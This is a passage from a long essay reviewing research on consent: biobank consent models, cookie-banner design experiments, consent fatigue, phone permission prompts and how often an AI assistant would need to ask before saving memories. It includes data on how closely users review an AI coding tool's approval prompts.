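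Surveys don't settle which kind of consent donors prefer, because the answers depend on the question. *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* (Muller, van Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 902 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel, in which 69.8% preferred to consent to a broad range of research rather than to a specific question. Respondents also liked the idea of changing their choices over time, and 71.3% wanted to hear when someone reused their data. Haas and colleagues cite a Japanese survey in which 60.9% preferred specific or dynamic consent, and an American review in which people supported broad consent only when it was the sole option.

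The most detailed evidence for broad consent comes from UK Biobank. Its participants had agreed to let it use their medical records, and it wanted to know whether this covered tissue that hospitals had kept after biopsies. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, thought fresh consent might be necessary. The consent form didn't mention tissue, and in an earlier survey about half of respondents hadn't realised their records might include any. In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) put the question to 94 participants in 12 focus groups across England, Scotland and Wales.

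Some participants had forgotten what they had agreed to, and several had never thought about stored tissue. Nearly all were happy for UK Biobank to use it and didn't want to be asked again. They thought new requests would waste money, slow research, and might drive people out of the study through inconvenience. One predicted that "people will get bored and just go yeah it's OK". They saw ethical decisions as the biobank's responsibility ("leave it up to them, it's their job"). Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants treat consent as the "opening act" of a relationship, which the biobank has to maintain through communication and good conduct. The researchers accept that some new kinds of research may need new consent, and suggest working out with participants which ones.

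The participants were not representative of all donors. Nearly half were in their seventies, 90 of the 94 were white, and they took part unpaid, more than a decade after joining the biobank. Anyone who had left over a disagreement was absent. A UK Biobank staff member attended every group to answer questions at the end, and the research began as work for the biobank's ethics committee. The groups show that a donor can forget the details, understand the arrangement and sincerely prefer to leave the decisions to others, but not how many donors feel that way.

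This kind of trust also depends on conditions that can change. Participants mentioned ethical review, the absence of scandals, and the reminders in almost every message that they could withdraw. *Consent and its discontents* cites the philosopher Heather Widdows's warning that UK Biobank's broad consent would work only if the safeguards around it were effective. It adds that UK Biobank has since replaced the independent council that oversaw its ethics rules with an in-house committee. That change may matter to donors who relied on the council. Ana doesn't have even an in-house committee overseeing her assistant.

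### The trial nobody has run

Supporters and critics have argued about dynamic consent for well over a decade with very little experimental evidence. Mascalzoni and colleagues did not formally evaluate CHRIS, which has used dynamic consent from the start and so has no earlier period for comparison. Wallace and Miola noted in 2021 that researchers had published little empirical work with participants in long-term health studies. The Australian figures are much larger than any before them, but Haas and colleagues observed how people used a website rather than running an experiment.

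Each randomised study tested one part of the consent process. The Houston researchers tested tiered consent with one chance to choose again, Sanderson and colleagues tested tiered consent for a hypothetical biobank, and Golembiewski and colleagues tested a better explanation of broad consent. No randomised trial seems to have compared a working dynamic consent platform with broad consent and followed the donors for years. Claims that dynamic consent keeps people in a study, or makes their choices reflect what they want, therefore rest on the experience of the teams that run it. The claim that it exhausts donors is no better supported, since critics have mostly inferred it from how people behave in other settings.

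Such a trial would randomly assign new donors to one system or the other. After five years, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions and check which group's recorded choices still matched their answers. An easier version would keep one platform and vary the reminders. Some donors would get only a settings page, others would get a yearly email listing their current choices, and a third group would have to confirm or change those choices. The Australian website could have tested the position of the page even more easily, by putting the ten questions in the sign-up sequence for a random half of its 18,000 users.

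## How far does the design of a cookie banner decide the answer?

A website can show each new visitor a different consent form and count the clicks within days. Researchers have therefore run trials online of a kind that biobanks lack, and the largest body of evidence on how people answer tiered requests comes from cookie banners.

A *cookie* is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. European law lets sites set some cookies without asking, such as those that keep a login or shopping basket working. Sites need permission for the rest, including those that count visits or let advertisers recognise the same person from site to site. The *cookie banner* is the box that asks for this permission. Its opening screen, the first layer, usually has a button to accept everything and may have one to refuse everything. A "settings" button leads to a second layer, where the visitor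 can allow some purposes, such as statistics, and refuse others, such as marketing. In Europe, sites must also let people change their answer later.

A banner offers tiered and revisable consent, much as Copilot's memory settings do. The answer it collects could have three problems. A different layout might have produced a different answer, the visitor might not know what the button did, or the answer might not match what the visitor wants. Each problem needs its own evidence, because a layout can change people's answers without confusing them, and people can misunderstand a neutral banner.

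### Ticked boxes and empty boxes

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed different cookie banners, in rotation, to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. Most visitors came to the site to read about products. One experiment compared nine designs, each seen by about 4,000 people. Some listed four optional purposes with a box beside each, and the boxes were either already ticked or empty.

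On one website, among visitors who accepted or refused all cookies, 84% accepted when the banner's boxes were already ticked and 0.16% accepted when they were empty. The website also tried a plain banner with equal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, and *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) puts acceptance at 72% with that design. The site, the cookies and the sort of visitor were the same each time.

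A visitor who wants the banner to go away will press "Submit" whether its boxes are ticked or empty. The near-universal refusal when the boxes start empty therefore probably involves as little thought as the acceptance when they start ticked. The median visitor spent seven or eight seconds on these banners. The 0.16% is not a reliable measure of support for cookies.

Utz and colleagues also obtained three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites. On sites where the boxes were already ticked, 98.8% of users accepted, compared with 5.6% on sites where they were empty. The websites had chosen their own designs, so other differences between them may have contributed to this gap, but it is close to the one in the experiment.

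Memory that is on by default works like a pre-ticked box in a cookie banner, except that most users never see the box. If nearly all of ChatGPT's users have memory on, we can infer very little from that about how many want it.

### Hiding a button and colouring a button

European law no longer accepts pre-ticked boxes as consent, so a site that wants more acceptances can instead move the refuse button to the banner's second screen, or keep it on the first and make the accept button more eye-catching. Designers and regulators call layouts that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make *dark patterns*.

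Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested the first method on 40 people in the United States. According to Bielova and colleagues, people refused 45% of the time when both buttons were on the first layer and 23% of the time when they had to go to the second layer to refuse.

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a much larger test on real websites. 563 American adults installed a browser extension that replaced each site's cookie banner with one of six designs, chosen at random, and passed their answer on to the site whenever it could. The participants visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. When they saw the most neutral design that week, they accepted all cookies 61% of the time, refused all of them 14% of the time, and closed the banner with the X 22% of the time.

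Hiding the refuse button cut refusals by 9.4 percentage points in ordinary browsing, or about two thirds, and by 17.8 points on the assigned sites, or three quarters. Yet acceptances rose by only five points in the first case and eight in the second. The other people who would have refused closed the box or went into the settings and allowed a few categories. Hiding the *accept* button, which no real site would do, had an even bigger effect. Acceptance fell from 61% to about 18%, and most of the people who would have accepted closed the box instead. Opening the settings page took about four extra seconds, which was enough to put most people off.

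Changing the order or colours of the buttons had little effect. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing, and greying out the other buttons as well had no measurable further effect.

A British experiment is poor evidence against the finding on hidden buttons. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, asked 228 people to judge the look of eight invented news websites, each with a banner that used a different combination of a preselected option, a coloured button and a hidden refusal. People agreed 94% of the time, whatever the design, and only 4% varied their answer. That left almost no room for a design to raise acceptance.

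The same team then reversed the designs to favour refusal and tested them on 255 new participants. Agreement averaged 53%. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that a person would refuse, and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by two and a half. Colouring the refuse button blue again made no noticeable difference.

Bielova and colleagues found that using colour to highlight the decline button substantially increased refusal, contrary to the British result. Working with the French data protection authority, they sent 3,947 adults in France to three fictional online shops to look up facts about products. Participants saw one of six banners on the first two shops and a neutral banner on the third. The studies differed in task, country and the exact contrast between the buttons, and any of these could explain the different results.

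Two other designs had the strongest effect in France. One replaced the usual labels with "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", and the other used traffic-light colours and familiar symbols. People who had seen a design that changed their answers also answered differently on the third shop's neutral banner, so a banner can influence later choices. The whole session lasted about seven minutes, which is too short to show how long that influence lasts.

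People learn something about what they are choosing from the new labels, but from the traffic lights they mostly learn which answer somebody else thinks is right. Both designs increase refusals, so a rise in refusals alone doesn't show that people have chosen more freely.

In a smaller experiment, *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019), some of 150 university students saw a form with a highlighted "select all" button that accepted every purpose, whichever boxes they had ticked. The form still showed all the options, but students who saw the button accepted more purposes than the control group.

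All five of these teams varied the design, but they differ in what else they measured:

| Study | Participants | Evidence on understanding | Evidence on whether the answer matched people's wishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utz and colleagues | 82,890 visitors to a German website | Survey of 110 visitors | None |
| Machuletz and Böhme | 150 students in two countries | Memory of the choice | Regret after a reminder |
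| Graßl and colleagues | 228 and 255 people in the UK | Reading and memory of the choice | General concern about privacy |
| Bielova and colleagues | 3,947 people in France | Knowledge of cookies | General preferences, and whether people would reconsider |
| Farronato and colleagues | 563 people in the United States | Beliefs about what closing the box does | Stated value of privacy, and reasons for choosing |

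### What people think the buttons do

Most people know roughly what cookies are for. Fewer than 4% of Farronato and colleagues' participants were unsure, and three quarters could name a downside of sharing data, such as lost privacy. They knew much less about the banner itself. About 52% thought that closing the box with the X meant refusing cookies, and 22% thought it meant accepting them. American websites normally collect data unless the visitor objects, so most participants were wrong or didn't know.

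Utz and colleagues asked visitors what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline". Of the 94 who answered, 28 expected the site to shut them out, 17 expected parts of it to stop working, and 12 thought the site would carry on as if they had accepted. Only four said they would still be able to read the page. Very few visitors took the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested or annoyed, so the proportions are rough. Some of these fears are reasonable, since some websites do turn people away.

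Few people read the text that might correct them. In Graßl and colleagues' first experiment, participants said they had read the request completely in 10% of cases and not at all in 40%. Only 2.6% of their recollections of their answers were wrong, but nearly all of them had given the same answer eight times. In the second experiment, where answers varied more, 15% of recollections were wrong. Students in Machuletz and Böhme's study were also worse at recalling their choice if they had seen the "select all" button.

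Reading a cookie banner would not always help people understand what they are agreeing to. Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, analysed the banners of 200 websites and found that readability formulas put the text at the level of a college graduate. Substituting plain descriptions of each purpose lowered it to the level of a 12- or 13-year-old. But some banners never stated their purposes properly, and simpler wording can't supply the missing information.

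Memory settings can mislead users in the same way as the X, as when someone takes Vibe's off switch for a delete button.

### What people say they want

After Machuletz and Böhme reminded their students of what they had accepted, those who had seen the "select all" button regretted their choice more often than the control group and thought the form more deceptive. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that a design can produce answers people don't want, though it comes from 150 students in a classroom.

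Farronato and colleagues estimated what people meant to choose by combining each person's clicks with what that person believed closing the banner did. Someone who closed it thinking this meant "no" had presumably meant to refuse. By this measure, about 62% of people meant to accept cookies during ordinary browsing and 30% meant to refuse. Only 14% clicked the refuse button on the neutral banner, so about half of those who wanted to refuse seem to have closed the banner instead, which on a typical American site lets tracking go ahead. This happened without manipulation, since the banner showed all the options plainly.

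General attitudes to privacy are a poor guide to what people click. Participants who said they valued privacy highly were only seven percentage points more likely to refuse. Athar, Gosain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 428 Indian internet users for *Nobody should control the end user*, and 82% called themselves privacy-conscious about their browsing history. Concern often did not lead to refusal, but almost half also reported trouble finding or using the "Reject" option. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media, who reported their own behaviour.

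Some people probably tell researchers that privacy matters only to be polite, since saying so takes no effort. In the data, they look the same as people who value privacy but can't find the button to refuse cookies.

### Behind the settings button

Bećirović and colleagues cite an industry count from 2023 in which only 0.4% of users opened the cookie banner's detailed settings, while 68% ignored or closed the banner, 25% accepted everything and 5% refused everything. They also cite a German survey in which 33% of internet users said they customise their choices. The two figures come from different groups, but the gap is so wide that many respondents must be describing what they would like to do, or what they did once.

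Farronato and colleagues' participants allowed some categories of cookies and refused others in 3% of cases on the neutral banner. On the assigned sites this rose to 8% when the refuse button was missing, because some people went looking for it and ended up refusing only some categories. Selective choices were quite sensible, with 83% allowing cookies for preferences and functions and 7% allowing cookies for selecting and measuring advertisements. The second layer therefore records real distinctions, but only from the few people who reach it.

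Moving the categories to the first layer, as Utz and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem by itself. When the boxes started empty, between 1% and 4% of visitors ticked at least one. When the boxes were already ticked, 7% unticked a category, and 10% unticked a company if the banner named companies such as YouTube and Facebook. People may find it easier to have an opinion about YouTube than about "social media". But six of the seven people who commented on the longer list complained about the amount of text or the number of options.

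The number of purposes listed matters less when the list is short. Machuletz and Böhme compared consent requests covering one purpose and three, and found no significant difference in what students accepted or how they felt about it. This suggests that a few tiers would not be too many, although three is far fewer than the dozen or so questions in the South Tyrol biobank study.

Web users tend not to open the second layer of a cookie banner, just as most of the Australian couples never opened their separate page of questions. Claude's one-time notice about sensitive topics has an advantage here because it shows the user a single layer, while users have to look for Copilot's separate switches.

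### What websites do now

In August 2018, three months after the GDPR came into force, Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 banners from popular European websites. About 86% gave visitors no real choice, even behind a settings button, and 57% used colours, pre-ticked boxes or similar methods to steer people towards accepting.

Banners have improved since then. In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), Grossman, Smith and colleagues visited 2,579 websites in December 2024 and classified the banners by hand. They judged 45% of the relevant sites fully compliant with the GDPR and regulators' guidance. Using a computer vision model that estimates which parts of an image attract the eye, they found that 38% of the compliant banners still drew attention to the accept button through size, position or colour. The usual method, which looks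 for a highlighted button, would have found only 27%.

If Farronato and colleagues are right that colour and order change acceptance by less than four percentage points, sites that now rely on these features have replaced a strong method of steering visitors with a weak one, and the law has done some good. Grossman and colleagues also found that 14% of EU websites showed a more compliant banner to a visitor in Paris than to one in New York, which suggests that some companies comply only where they expect enforcement.

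In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) describe an automated survey of 14,000 websites, run between January and October 2025. They report that refusing took more clicks than accepting, or wasn't offered at all, on about 61% of the banners they found on European sites. About 8% asked visitors who refused to pay, though some sites may fall into both groups. The software seems to have missed things, however. It recorded no highlighted accept buttons, which can't be right given what Grossman and colleagues saw, and no banners that hid the refusal behind "more options", which is hard to reconcile with the 61%. The share of banners that make refusing difficult or impossible is probably substantial, but this survey doesn't measure it precisely.

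### Taking consent back

Researchers know far less about what people do after they first answer a cookie banner. None of the five experiments tracked whether people later withdrew their consent, and the surveys of websites counted the ways to withdraw it but not how many people used them.

Singh and colleagues found 838 banners on European sites, and on 358 of the sites (43%) the software could find no way to withdraw consent. It classed withdrawal as hard on 275 (57%) of the other 480, which leaves about a quarter of all the sites with an easy way to withdraw. The test was strict, because a site failed if its banner didn't mention the right to withdraw, even if a link at the bottom of the page worked well. But a visitor who doesn't know about the right is unlikely to look for the link.

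Refusing at the start doesn't always work either. On 23% of the European banners, the site still set cookies after the software clicked the refuse button. Some of these may have been cookies that sites can set without permission, so sites probably ignored refusals less often than that.

If somebody did count withdrawals of cookie consent, a low number would be even weaker evidence that people were content than the low number in South Tyrol, where participants at least received regular newsletters. Website visitors usually get no reminder, and about four in ten of the European sites gave them no way to withdraw.

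### Is accepting just a sensible thing to do?

Clicking "accept" without reading may be a reasonable use of time. Farronato and colleagues' participants spent 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited about 53 websites a week. If every site asked, answering would take about six and a half minutes a week, which Farronato and colleagues value at about $4 at the average American wage. Reading the explanations would take many times longer, and the harm from one more cookie is usually small and hard to see.

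Some of the evidence supports this. Most people accepted cookies when the banner was neutral, and the most common reason they gave was that they trusted the site (39%), followed by convenience (22%) and making the site work properly (18%). They accepted less often on adult, political and government websites, and more often on sites they normally visited. A later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) adds a follow-up survey in which separate American and European samples had similar attitudes to the original participants, so the pattern may not be limited to people who installed the extension.

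Farronato and colleagues also estimate that the banner that would serve people best shows every option plainly and treats closing the box as acceptance, because that is what most people prefer. They value the gain over current American practice at 60 cents per person per week. This figure deserves less confidence than the counts of clicks, because it depends partly on what people think clicking the X does, and the paper's description of the model swaps the share who thought it meant accepting with the share who thought it meant refusing.

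The defence also explains some of the effect of design. A person who barely cares either way will take whichever option is easiest to reach, and four seconds of extra effort may well be more than the decision is worth to them. A swing from 0.16% to 84% could therefore happen without harming anyone.

*Ban Cookie Banners*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, treats much the same behaviour as a disaster for consent because people click "accept" or "reject" automatically to get where they are going. Both sides agree that people click with little thought, but they disagree about whether permission given this way should count for much. The answer depends on the consequences of giving it.

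Indifference can't explain everything in the experiments. Some of Machuletz and Böhme's students regretted their choice when reminded of it, which people who don't care have no reason to do. Someone who closes the box believing that this refuses cookies has made a mistake, however small the stakes. Graßl and colleagues' first group agreed to requests that mentioned no benefit, even though on two of the eight sites the option to refuse was on the same screen and took no more clicks than agreeing. Saving time doesn't explain agreement on those two sites. Habit might, and so might the belief that refusing will keep them off the site. People who accept because of that belief are choosing sensibly, but the belief is false, which is a good reason to correct it.

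The estimate of what serves people best also leaves out effects on others, as Farronato and colleagues acknowledge. One person's browsing helps companies draw conclusions about similar people, but it barely affects any particular stranger. With an assistant's memory, the person affected can be someone specific, like Ana's sister.

People have less reason to skip an explanation of an assistant's memory than to skip a cookie banner. Ana has only one or two assistants, so she could spend a few minutes reading a clear explanation that covered everything she writes for a year. She would also be agreeing to the storage of a record of her illness.

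## When do repeated requests stop informing people?

Ana's assistant could ask for her permission before it saves each fact. The usual objection is *consent fatigue*, a decline in attention or care caused by repeated requests for permission. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of the phrase. Someone who accepts cookies without reading the first banner they ever see may be hurried or indifferent, but they aren't fatigued. People often cite the banner experiments as evidence of fatigue, but that evidence is weak because the experiments mostly compared designs and didn't follow anyone from a first request to a hundredth.

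### Four reasons for not reading

People use "consent fatigue" for at least four different things.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, define *habituation* as a decreased response to repeated stimulation. It is involuntary. A habituated person sees a consent box and clicks without taking it in, much as someone living near a railway stops hearing the trains.

*Deliberate inattention* is a decision that consent requests aren't worth the time to read. A person can make it after one request, or before seeing any, and it may be a good decision.

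*Resignation* is the belief that the answer makes no difference. Athar and colleagues cite research by Hoffmann and others on "privacy cynicism", in which distrust of companies leads people to disengage. The ChatGPT user who doubted that the company really deletes anything had a reason to feel resigned. Resignation depends on what people think happens after they refuse, and a single bad experience could produce it.

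*Attrition by design* happens when a company repeats a request, or makes refusing slow, until people who want to refuse give in. They may read every request in full, but they become less willing to keep refusing.

All four can end in the same click, so researchers can't use acceptance rates to tell them apart. But the four should differ in what restores people's attention or leads them to refuse again, and in how people describe their choices afterwards.

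| Cause | What should reverse it | What people should report afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | A request that looks different | Little memory of the request, or a wrong memory of their answer |
| Deliberate inattention | Visibly higher stakes | A reason for not reading, and no regret |
| Resignation | Evidence that refusing works | A wish to refuse, and doubt that it would have helped |
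| Attrition by design | One refusal that lasts | Early refusals, then regret at giving in |

The tests are imperfect because a habituated person may not notice that the stakes have risen, and one person can be both habituated and resigned. Still, they show why we can learn more about people's reasons from Machuletz and Böhme, who measured recall and regret among 150 students, than from a count of several million clicks.

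### What repetition does to attention

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and button labels stressing that the decision was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychology would predict that politeness helps. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly, as measured by how long they took and whether they opened the online help. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that licence agreements, which block the way until the user agrees, have trained people to click through anything similar.

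Böhme and Köpsell's experiment varied the wording and look of the request, not the number of requests, so the claim that repetition trained people to accept is an inference. Some users may have learned from the voluntary wording that they could refuse. But if Böhme and Köpsell are right, habits formed on one kind of request carry over to others, and a person can already be in the habit of accepting when an AI assistant first asks to remember them.

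In a three-week field experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked whether people heeded warnings about app permissions. One group saw warnings that always looked the same, and another saw warnings whose appearance changed, for example with new animations. Adherence fell substantially over the three weeks, but more slowly when the appearance varied. The Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings* reports that by the end, nearly 80% of people who saw the varying warnings still behaved safely, compared with 55% of those who saw static ones. A new animation adds no information about the risk, so its effect is good evidence of habituation. It is less clear that varying the warnings would keep working for a year, since people can presumably get used to animations too.

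The newest figures come from AI agents, which also ask for approval most often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, long asked users to approve individual commands before running them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show much, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they can refuse when a request gives them something to judge.

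Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That drop fits the definition of consent fatigue better than almost anything in the banner research, but it is the smaller part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Nothing they approved in the test environment could hurt them, so many may have decided not to bother checking. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that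 people review badly.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some are surely tired of prompts, but some may have found a better way to monitor the tool. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the tool run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that this share grows with experience, but it concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Either way, fewer approvals needn't mean less care. Someone who let an assistant save memories freely and read through its memory page every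 month would be paying more attention than someone who clicked "yes" to every item.

A person can approve something without controlling it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, argues that effective oversight requires a person who understands the situation and has the power and authority to intervene, not just someone nominally "in the loop".

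### Asking once, at first use

Phone apps use sensitive data too often for anyone to approve every request. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 36 people used modified Android phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million occasions on which apps used something that a permission protects. Apps got access to sensitive data, mainly location, about 213 times an hour for each user. Yet when the researchers showed participants screenshots from their week and told them what an app had been reading at the time, 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the requests. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. For example, one participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location.

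Phone makers settled on asking the first time an app wants a type of data, then applying the answer from then on. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested how well this matches people's wishes. Over an average of 32 days, they occasionally used phone prompts to ask 131 people whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Participants wanted to block 60% of these actions. The answer they gave at first use matched their later answers 84% of the time.

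A single early question works fairly well, but it predictably fails when circumstances change. A person says yes to a map app while looking for a street, and the app goes on to read their location when they aren't using it. Wijesekera and colleagues found that many people's answers depended on whether the app was visible at the time and what else they were doing. Ana's answer in March has the same problem.

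Wijesekera and colleagues trained software to predict each person's answer from past decisions and habits, such as whether they locked the screen, and to ask only when it was unsure. It was right at least 95% of the time and needed fewer prompts. This looks worthwhile for phone permissions, but correctly predicting that someone would agree doesn't mean they have agreed. The software also needs a profile of the person's privacy habits to make the prediction, and whether to allow such a profile is what the person would be deciding.

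### Notices that people did act on

The best evidence that repeated messages can inform people also comes from phones. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) followed 23 Android users for 22 days. In the first week they only recorded what the apps did. In the second, they gave participants a permission manager, a screen for switching off each app's access. Nearly everyone tried it, and 15 people switched off 272 permissions in total. The share of participants opening the manager then fell from 39% on the tenth day of the study to fewer than 10% a few days later.

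In the last eight days, the researchers sent each person one notice a day. It gave the number of times apps had read their location, contacts, calendar or call log, named three of the apps, and included a button to change the settings. Twenty-two of the 23 participants reviewed their permissions again, and 16 of them together restricted 122 more permissions. Participants opened the permission manager 69 times in this phase, 53 of them in response to a notice. One participant, told of 4,182 accesses, said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone."

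In response to their first notice, 16 of the 23 participants went to their settings, but people were less likely to do so when a second notice about the same kind of data arrived four days later. Almuhimedi and colleagues think people's preferences hadn't changed in so short a time, so they had nothing to change. If so, ignoring the second notice was deliberate and reasonable. But people could equally have become habituated, since the notices looked alike, and we can't tell which from this study.

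The recorded responses did not always reflect what participants wanted. One participant who clicked "Keep sharing my location" explained that she had been at work and would have changed the setting if she'd had time. Another dismissed a notice as fast as he could when it covered his running app during a run. A company that logged these clicks would record the first as a new permission, though she never meant to give one.

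The study had no control group, and the highlighted button steered people towards reviewing their settings. The notices also concerned permissions already in force, and people could ignore them without consequence, unlike a request that blocks the screen until someone answers. Even so, the experiment shows that people returned to a settings page they had stopped visiting when something specific reminded them of it. The Australian couples who revised their choices after an email about the website's closure did much the same.

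### How often would an assistant have to ask?

How much fatigue threatens consent to memory depends on how many requests people would get. Dash and colleagues studied donated ChatGPT conversations and found that ChatGPT saved 2,050 memories in 1,058 conversations, which contained 22,971 exchanges (a user message and its reply). A request at every save would therefore have interrupted about one exchange in eleven.

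Requests that frequent would be tiresome, but those exchanges come only from conversations in which ChatGPT saved something, and these were long, at about 22 exchanges each. The rate over all use is much lower. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger collection from which Dash and colleagues took their 80 people. It holds 825,672 exchanges from 300 users, in conversations that average six exchanges. If the 80 were typical of the 300, they had about 220,000 exchanges between them, and a request at every save would have interrupted about one exchange in 107.

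The company could also ask less often. It could ask once at the end of a conversation about everything saved from it, or ask only about some kinds of information. The last two rows of the table use Dash and colleagues' shares for personal data (28%) and for the GDPR's special categories (7%).

| When the assistant asks | Requests to 80 people | Per person | In conversations with a save | Over all use (estimate) |
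| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At every save | 2,050 | 26 | 1 exchange in 11 | 1 in 107 |
| Once per conversation | 1,058 | 13 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 208 |
| Only for personal data | about 574 | 7 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 384 |
| Only for special-category data | about 144 | 2 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,534 |

Karnam and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT for 714 days on average, so 26 requests would be roughly one a month. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because the collection goes back to 2022 and ChatGPT had no memory before 2024. The requests would also come in bunches, so a typical user might see two in one long conversation and then none for several weeks.

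The conversations donated from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan give a similar result. Zaman and Hoque found memory saves in 7,051 of 179,057 conversations, or about one in 25. Asking once in each of those conversations would mean one request for every 154 messages that users sent. The median user in that group sent 427 messages and would have seen about three requests at that rate. Asking about each separate entry that Garimella counted would raise the rate to about one request for every 90 messages.

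Heavy users would see many more requests. Asking only about sensitive items also requires the assistant to recognise them, and GPT-4o's labels for personal data often differed from those of Dash and colleagues' annotators. An assistant that made similar mistakes would fail to ask about some items that matter and ask about others that don't. The requests would also be unevenly spread, because only about 54% of participants had at least one special-category memory. Those participants would see three or four requests each, and the others would see none.

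All these counts describe memory stored as separate entries. ChatGPT's newer memory is a continually updated summary, so there is no single moment of saving at which to ask for consent. OpenAI would have to choose an interval, such as a monthly review of what had changed, and the number of requests would then depend on its policy instead of on how much people type.

### Which findings carry over to memory

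Biobanks, websites and assistants ask for consent in such different conditions that a result from one can easily fail in another.

| | Biobank (as in South Tyrol) | Cookie banner | Assistant memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of requests | A dozen questions at enrolment, then one for each sub-study or major change | About 53 a week, if every site asked | None or one in most products; about one a month if ChatGPT asked at every save |
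| Stakes | Genetic and health data, kept for decades | Usually small for each answer, larger in total | Health, family and inferred traits, growing with use |
| Cost of refusing | Exclusion from the study for core questions, nothing for the rest | A few seconds; on some sites, access or a fee | Repeating oneself, and sometimes losing linked features |
| Who asks | A research team under ethical oversight | A website, often with advertising income at stake | The company that sells the assistant |
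| Does a person explain? | Yes, at the study centre | No | No, though the user can question the assistant, which may answer wrongly |

The numbers from phones and programming tools don't transfer to an assistant that asks about memory once or twice a month. Phone apps read sensitive data hundreds of times an hour, and Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's prompts required dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. None of these experiments tested such rare requests, so companies that leave memory on by default can't cite this research to show that asking would exhaust people. Fatigue is a more reasonable worry within one long conversation, where two or three requests could arrive in an hour.

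Habits probably transfer between similar requests, so a low number of memory requests is less reassuring. If Böhme and Köpsell are right, people's responses depend on how many similar boxes they have already clicked through, including those from other companies. People who have spent years dismissing cookie banners would bring that habit to a memory request with the same layout. The same problem would arise with an assistant that also carries out tasks and asks for approval of each step, because its rare question about saving information on an illness would appear among dozens of questions about opening files. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would by default stop asking for approval of each action, which may leave users with more attention for the remaining questions.

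Requests to save a memory have almost the same timing problem as the notice that covered the runner's screen, because they come while the user is busy with something else. If Ana is trying to finish a letter to her sister, she will press whichever button returns her to the letter. The assistant can't reliably save the question for the end of the conversation, because it can't tell when a conversation has ended. Ana may close the window without saying she is done, or come back to the same chat in three weeks.

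Wijesekera and colleagues' 84% figure comes from phones, and nobody has measured the equivalent for an assistant's memory. First answers are likely to fail there for the same reason they failed on phones, which is that the context changed, because an assistant's memory moves information between contexts all the time. The biobank result that transfers least is that very few people in South Tyrol revised their choices, since they received far more explanation and reminders than ChatGPT users do.

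Resignation may be a bigger problem for memory than for cookies, because visitors who refuse cookies seldom find out whether the site honored the refusal. Someone who deletes a memory and sees the assistant bring it up two days later, as happened in the FORGETMENOT tests, learns that refusing doesn't reliably work. Asking that person less often, or with a better-looking consent box, wouldn't restore their interest in the question.

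## Can a person consent to what an assistant will infer about them?

An assistant can show a user a fact and ask before saving it, so Ana could quickly answer "Shall I remember that you were ill?" But no company could have asked her in March whether to remember that she looks for reassurance, because the system hadn't drawn that conclusion yet and nobody could have predicted it. If people can't consent to such conclusions, asking more often or more clearly would protect only the less revealing part of what an assistant keeps.

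### From a quarrel to a character

By November, Ana's assistant could hold four kinds of information about her.

| Kind | Example | Where it came from | Could she have approved it in March? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated fact | She was ill and missed a family visit | Her own words | Yes |
| Summary | She has asked for help with messages to her sister, landlord, friend and manager | The system condensed several chats | Only in part, since most of the chats came later |
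| Inferred trait | She looks for reassurance | The system generalised from how she asks | No |
| Relational profile | She is on bad terms with her sister, and checks awkward messages with the assistant before sending them | The system combined several chats | No |

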